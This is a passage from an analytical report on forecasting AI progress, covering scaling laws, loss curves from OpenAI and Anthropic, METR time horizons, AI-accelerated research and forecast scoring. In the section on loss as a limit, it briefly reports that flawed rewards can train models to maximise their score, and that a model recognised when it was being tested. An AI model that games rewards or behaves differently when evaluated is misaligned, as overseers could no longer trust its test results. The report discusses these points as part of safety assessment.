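Nesov assumed that about an eighth of the parameters were active, which would put the total at around 3.6 trillion. The new estimate fits the disclosure, but so do many other combinations of size and data.

Even a correct parameter count would be weak evidence of which of two models is stronger. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that leading developers had released smaller models with surprisingly strong performance that year, but no larger ones that were dramatically better than the previous best. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the pattern in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

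Much of the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 came from OpenAI's circumstances at the time, though many people concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, scaling up post-training takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, and the experiments cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it scaled post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster who treated the smaller size as a permanent trend would have been extrapolating from a decision made under time pressure. OpenAI's pretraining losses have since fallen faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

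### Quantity, repetition and quality of data

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling the training tokens cuts the data term by 22%, which would lower Chinchilla's own loss by about 0.017. The formula assumes that the extra tokens are new text of the same kind, and developers of very large models may not have enough of it.

They can train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how many new tokens the repeated ones are worth:

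D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. For a trillion distinct tokens, this gives:

| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
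| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but even unlimited repetition would be equivalent to only about 16 trillion tokens. A developer who entered all 40 trillion processed tokens, including repeats, into the Chinchilla formula would predict a loss that is too low. The constant used to estimate the value of repeated text comes from models much smaller than today's. Larger models can memorise text in fewer passes, so it is safer to measure the effect again than to reuse that constant.

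Differences in data quality are harder to express in a formula. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in experiments that better data can improve a model's benchmark scores without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments for choosing between architectures, but not yet for choosing between datasets.

The choice of test text also affects comparisons between generations. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on much less code than their successors, so OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warns in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's test on its own code is a poor guide to those two models' general capabilities.

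The tokenizer matters too, because one with a larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer, longer tokens, and each long token is harder to predict. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.00, and another splits the same code into 225 tokens with an average loss of 1.11. Both have a loss of 0.36 bits per byte, even though the second model's loss per token is 11% higher.

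This may affect OpenAI's published curve. Mowshowitz points out that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the curve might not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, roughly twice as many as the old one. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 per new token, and the improvement to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about nine times as large as it appears.

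### Measuring algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually express improvements in methods and data as a compute multiplier. If reaching some level of performance took 10²⁵ operations in one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ in the next, algorithmic progress was fourfold. In the simplest statistical version, the forecaster fits

capability = a × log₁₀ C + b × t + constant

to a collection of models, where t is the release date in years. A model released a year later then needs 10^(b/a) times less compute for the same capability. Everything that improves models without adding to C ends up in b, including better architectures, cleaner data, stronger post-training and practice for the test.

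Estimates differ widely, partly because researchers hold different things constant:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8 and 5.3 times.
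- Ho and colleagues used their capability index from December 2025 instead of loss and found that the compute needed to match a frontier model's capability fell about sixfold each year. They describe the result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.
- Aaron Scher argued in December 2025 that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, might be as fast as 60 times a year.

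Over three years, these rates imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 22, 216 or 216,000.

A high catch-up rate helps forecast when cheap models will reach today's best scores, but it would greatly overstate how fast the frontier will move. A developer catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which a developer at the frontier can't do because no stronger model exists. The small model may also match the stronger one on benchmarks but not in other work.

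Some evidence also suggests that methods have improved unevenly. A general sixfold gain each year should have steadily raised the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute on most benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues found a lasting rise only in mathematics. Their data came mostly from models with published weights, so the results don't rule out fast progress at the companies that publish least.

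A single multiplier also assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this was wrong for the largest past improvement. They started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature explained less than another factor of 10, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

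Better algorithms are estimated to have made AI training about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" accounts for much of this gain with experiments that trained models at several scales. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than that of the LSTM, the older design it replaced, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this difference to large models brought the explained gain to a factor of 6,930, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained.

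The formula for the compute multiplier shows why a difference in exponents matters so much. If the old design's reducible loss falls as C^(−γ₁) and the new one's as C^(−γ₂), then

multiplier ∝ C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

With γ₁ = 0.15 and γ₂ = 0.18, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. If a new design performs the same as the old one at 10¹⁹ operations, the old one would need ten times as much compute to match it at 10²⁴. A developer who tested the new design only at the smaller scale would see no advantage and discard it.

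Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods for small models have improved much more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Their result also means that algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, improvements that help mainly at larger scales would stop adding to that progress, and the flat-compute forecasts in the first table would be too high.

### The loss histories from OpenAI and Anthropic

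Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no pretraining losses for recent frontier models. Pachocki published OpenAI's on 22 November, and Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's, which go back to Claude 1. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, gives the values from Anthropic's charts. These include AECI scores for both companies' models:

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
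|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown |

| Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's data | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
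| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and Anthropic's lower values are not meaningfully lower. OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities per token. The AECI scores are closer to a common scale, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as customers get them.

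Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as evidence that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, because GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the test used little text.

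Predicting AECI from loss alone can be misleading when training methods differ between models. A line fitted through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 predicts 128 for o3, which scored 149. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning account for most of that 21-point gap. The same line predicts 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra, close to its actual score of 176.4, but GPT-6.2 Astra also benefits from both methods, so the match is probably a coincidence.

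The relationship between loss and capability is also unstable across Anthropic's models. Each 0.01 drop in loss came with a gain of about 10 AECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, but only about 6.6 between Fable 5 and the November model. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but still scored lower. METR found a larger mismatch at OpenAI, where pretraining loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, but capability scores have not accelerated to match.

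We also can't work out from the loss alone how much effective compute OpenAI gained, because the irreducible loss of its code is unknown. If it is 0.6, the reducible loss fell by 47% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take about 36 times the effective compute if the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies. If the irreducible loss is 0.3, the reducible loss fell by only 24%, which would take less than 5 times the effective compute.

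### Should developers use loss as a shared measure?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He argues that loss stays informative when benchmarks do not. The tests that suited GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. He also argues that lower loss is the main source of new and surprising abilities, including ones that no test yet measures. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

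He admits several weaknesses. Loss is hard to compare between companies, corresponds to no task that anyone cares about, and misses progress outside pretraining. The loss curve will also flatten as it approaches its unknown minimum. Small improvements may then mean large gains in ability, so a forecaster could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because customers never use the pretrained model directly. To make a capability index look worse, they would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. If loss became a legal or voluntary limit,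 forecasters could no longer trust loss curves as a record of progress.

Kaplan's remaining objection to a cap on pretraining is that it would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Flawed rewards can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

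Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is clearly better for forecasting than loss alone, because loss gives early information about the base model and the indices then show what post-training has added. Pachocki's argument about unforeseen abilities still applies, though, since an index can only include tests that already exist.

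### Frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic's disclosure about compute may matter more to outside forecasters than its loss curve. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

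Overestimating a new model's compute relative to its predecessor's leads forecasters to underestimate algorithmic progress. Nesov's guess for Opus 4's compute fell by a factor of about four. If a forecaster's estimate was right for last year's model but four times too high for this year's, the year's algorithmic progress was four times what the forecaster calculated. If both estimates were too high by the same factor, correcting them would not change the estimated rate of progress. Forecasters therefore need to revise their whole series of compute estimates, not only the latest one.

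If progress is sixfold a year, a fourfold error in compute equals about nine months of progress. Nine months is therefore a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty in any forecast based on an outsider's guess at a closed model's compute.

The disclosure covers most models but not all, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more compute. Mythos Preview's jump could therefore still have come partly from a larger training run, which leaves open the question raised by *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Nesov still expects the next generation to need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10²⁷.

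A company's total research compute is a better guide for forecasters than the size of its largest training run, because it determines how quickly the company can find better methods. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

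Laws that cover models based on training compute face the same problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the older estimate of 2.8 times a year, this would take about 27 months.

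## Extending the trend of the best models through time

A forecaster can predict the score of the world's best model in 2028 by plotting the best score at each past date and extending the line. This requires no estimate of training compute, which is an advantage because outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of four. But the slope combines growth in compute with improvements in methods, so extending the line assumes that spending, chip supply and research will together keep producing the same yearly gain.

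### Measuring ability in human working time

Tracking a trend over several years requires a scale that new models do not quickly reach the top of. Capability indices are one such scale, and the time horizon, developed by METR, is another. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes humans when the model completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take people a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes around 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful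 attempts.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's length for people, h is the model's 50% time horizon and σ is the usual S-shaped function. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate r is

h × 2^(−ln(r / (1 − r)) / β)

With β = 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. This matches Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

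People often misread these figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that agents usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's first measurement. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

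The human times are also those of someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it.

### The trend and its revision

Among 13 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues counted a month of work as 167 hours, which is 200 times as long and would take 7.6 more doublings, or about four and a half years at the same pace. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, they forecast a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

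An exponential curve fitted these data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown, so tiny changes in them would greatly change the level at which the fitted curve flattens out.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing the total to 228 tasks and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89, but for the trend since 2019 it stayed at 196 days.

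Small differences in doubling time have large effects. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(730/d) in two years. Starting from five hours, close to Claude Opus 4.5's revised horizon, this gives:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Original seven-month trend | 11-fold | 55 hours |
| 131 days | Revised trend since 2023 | 48-fold | 240 hours |
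| 89 days | Revised trend since 2024 | 290-fold | 1,470 hours |

In working time, these horizons are about a week and a half, six weeks and nine months. Even in the middle row, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, allows growth of 23-fold to 113-fold.

An error matters less if it changes every horizon by the same factor. If every horizon were ten times too long, a milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or about 14 months if horizons double every 131 days.

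### Running out of hard tasks

The newest models are the most important for a forecast, but METR's test measures them least precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

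The intervals widen because a model's failures show where its limit lies, and strong models rarely fail. To see the effect, imagine a test with 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and assume that β is known to be 0.6. A standard interval for small samples gives:

| Tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 31 | 14 hours | 6 to 31 hours |
| 28 of 31 | 106 hours | 29 to 400 hours |
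| 31 of 31 | No estimate | At least 89 hours |

In practice, β and the task lengths are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

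Forecasters also estimate horizons from capability indices. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so by this rule a model scoring ten points higher would have a horizon of about 16 hours. The rule extends a relationship found in weaker models, so it cannot replace testing models on new tasks.

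### Whether progress has accelerated

The revised doubling times suggest that progress has sped up, but estimates from a shorter period use fewer models and are noisier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

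For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight descriptions of progress since 2023 or earlier. One was a single straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed a break wherever the data supported it. The other five were curves that accelerate smoothly, including the hyperbola

y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which goes to infinity at the date t₀. Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

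On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth, WeirdML, the single straight line did best. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

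A forecaster who misses such a break will predict too little progress. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 16 points a year for two more. A single line fitted to all four years has a slope of 12. If the faster rate continues, the line's prediction for a year after the data end is 8 points too low, which is six months of progress.

The pair of lines shows when progress changed but not why. The use of reinforcement learning, the length of reasoning and the amount of inference compute all increased within a few months of each other. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

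### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest evidence of a second acceleration comes from METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI in the research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records, including benchmark scores, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews.

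The main result was that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that without them, the scores could be read as a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace.

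METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the interval for AECI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, that share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

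The evidence for AI's share is harder to assess than the change in AECI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time. METR (2026) ran another trial with 57 developers, but it may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most, so its estimate of AI's benefit could have been far too low.

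Records of output avoid this problem but need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

At least part of the acceleration may have other explanations. Naam observes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors during some of this period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's result on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its AI agents. METR adds that its estimate might be too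 high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate might be too low if growth has continued to accelerate.

Outsiders cannot resolve these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The rise in AECI is fairly well supported, since Anthropic has published scores for many of the models, but the 80% attribution rests mainly on METR's judgement.

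### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

A straight-line forecast assumes that the pace of progress does not depend on how capable the models already are. That assumption fails if better models speed up research, because each gain then brings the next one sooner.

We can measure future progress, y, in years of progress at the old pace. A developer now moving at twice that pace has dy/dt = 2. Two invented rules show how feedback could change this. In the first, the pace rises by 0.5 for each unit of progress, so dy/dt = 2 + 0.5y. In the second, the pace doubles with every two units, so dy/dt = 2 × 2^(y/2). Solving the equations gives:

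| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Constant double pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weaker feedback | 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Stronger feedback | 1.2 | 3.4 | No finite value |

Under the stronger rule, progress becomes infinite after about 17 months. That is impossible, so the rule would have to fail before then, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. But for six months the last three rows are nearly the same. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish between them, so today's scores fit both a steady double pace and one that is about to increase sharply.

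The choice between these forecasts depends on whether bottlenecks will slow progress. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's assessment in its November 2026 forecasts, which Mowshowitz quotes. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median date of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group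 calculated that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of its original scenario.

These forecasts depend on a doubled pace in 2026, on the feedback continuing, and on gains on checkable tasks carrying over to the rest of research. Mowshowitz considers the update broadly correct but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

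Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He used internal data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI completes their researchers' tasks. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimated a horizon at 80% success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the capability index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

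Some of the gap probably arises because the two sources use different people's working time. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, and those researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Even the full gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at one doubling every 131 days, provided that AI performance improves as fast on real work as on the benchmark.

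The evidence on that condition is mixed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update to its internal data, agents' estimated success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's formula with β = 0.6, these gains imply that the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.4 in seven months, compared with 3.1 under the 131-day trend. Progress on OpenAI's longer tasks therefore shows no sign of lagging behind the benchmark, although Naam found slow growth at 80% success.

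The two results can both be right. An 80% horizon depends on short tasks, where an unclear request may matter more than the task's length. If 10% of tasks were impossible for reasons like this, the model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon would fall by more than half. Naam tried to correct for this, but the correction is uncertain. The success rates are also uncertain, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

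Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve finished models. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026).

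Other tests had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its capability index. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

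Models can score low on such tasks and still be improving quickly. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on both messier and cleaner ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Few of these tasks required the kind of judgement needed to choose a research direction, so it remains an open question whether progress is slow on the work that matters most to feedback.

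Slow progress in judgement would limit how much AI could speed up its own development, however well models wrote code. If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go five times as fast, and further improvement at the automated part would not speed it up any more.

### If compute grows more slowly

Time horizons have grown while compute was growing rapidly, and that growth in compute may not last. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the two have grown in proportion, so slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in horizons. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time of horizons from 131 days to 262. Horizons would then grow 7-fold in two years instead of 48-fold.

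*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It gave much the same reason as Ord, that developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it takes a large share of their compute. Anthropic's progress has so far sped up instead, but one company's results do not establish the trend for the whole frontier.

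METR found that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but compute was still growing, and the doubled pace may depend on that growth. AI researchers might make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods, but they also need chips to test their ideas. METR's view that compute will not be a significant bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. Anyone forecasting for 2028 or later should therefore state how much compute they assume developers will have, and give a second date for the case in which developers have much less.

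## Checking a forecast against what happened

Many published forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. Some were close, but that does not by itself prove that the method was good. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of landing within two points of the answer, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will.

### Telling skill from luck

A forecaster can test a method in advance with a backtest, which hides the later data. The forecaster fits the curve to models released before some date, using no later information, and predicts the scores of models released afterward. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats. If the forecaster tries many methods and keeps the one with the lowest backtest error, that error will understate how wrong the method tends to be, because the method did best partly by luck.

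A forecast's error is hard to judge without a simple baseline to compare it with, such as assuming that the best score will not change. A miss of 6 points is impressive if the baseline missed by 30, but not if it missed by 5.

The forecaster should also publish an interval. If it is meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − a, a standard way to score it is

score = width + (2/a) × distance from the interval to the outcome

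The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 82% and three people gave 80% intervals, so a = 0.2 and each point outside costs 10:

| Interval | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% to 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The interval from 50% to 80% scores best even though it missed the outcome, because it was fairly narrow and the miss was small. One result is still weak evidence. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. But scores on ten benchmarks in one year are not independent, since a new training method can raise them all together.

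### A forecast from early 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. The general measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues had used, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

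The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models were:

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
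| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Predicting scores through Elo gave the worst result when starting from compute and the second best when starting from release date. This ranking is noisy because few models were on the frontier. Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date, and then scores from Elo, because release dates and Elo ratings are public for almost all frontier models. Some of their test windows were only two months long, while their main forecast looked almost a year ahead.

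The researchers predicted scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repairs, and Cybench has 40 cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 matches a human expert. For the first two benchmarks, they made a low forecast from 17 models run in their own simple scaffold and a high forecast that also used the best public results. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in theirs and 62.2% in the best public one.

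Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people who answered a survey about a year earlier:

| | Best score around the end of 2024 | High forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
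| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 (low forecast only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

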